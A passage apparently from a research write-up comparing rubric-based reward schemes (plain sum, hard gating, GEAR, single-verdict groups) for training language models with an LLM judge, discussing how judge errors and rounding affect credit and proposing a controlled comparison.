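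Judge errors probably explain some of the rest. Hard gating should keep all of a child's credit when its parent criteria are met. But when the judge scored both a parent and its child at 0.5 or more, hard gating kept only 19% of the child's score on average. Most of these children presumably lost credit because of another parent or a criterion further up the chain. In the clinical study, the judge read all the criteria in a group and gave a single verdict, so separate errors had less chance to multiply.

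Rounding the parent's score to pass or fail may matter more than how strict the penalty is. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* also tested a much stricter version of GEAR, in which a child whose parent fails keeps only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of its score if the link is strong and 13% if it is weak. This version is almost as strict as hard gating, but it uses the parent's fractional score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. With the Qwen model, it averaged 68.0 across the three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for the plain sum and 64.0 for hard gating.

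Fan and colleagues also found that rounding discards useful information. Replacing Mistral-7B's raw scores with yes-or-no verdicts reduced the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.3% to 31.4%, largely by creating ties. With a stronger judge, the share fell from 84.9% to 62.8%.

A direct comparison would use the same prompts, rubrics and judge to train copies of one policy under at least five rewards: a plain sum, hard gating, GEAR, groups with a single verdict, and groups that multiply separate verdicts. It would score every policy on both the type of rubric used in training and the physicians' separate criteria, include blind comparisons by clinicians, and repeat the experiment with a weaker and a stronger judge. If groups with a single verdict beat the sum but groups that multiply verdicts did not, the judge's accumulated errors would be the likely cause. If hard gating beat the sum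 on the physicians' criteria but lost to it on the rubric, the two studies would not conflict.
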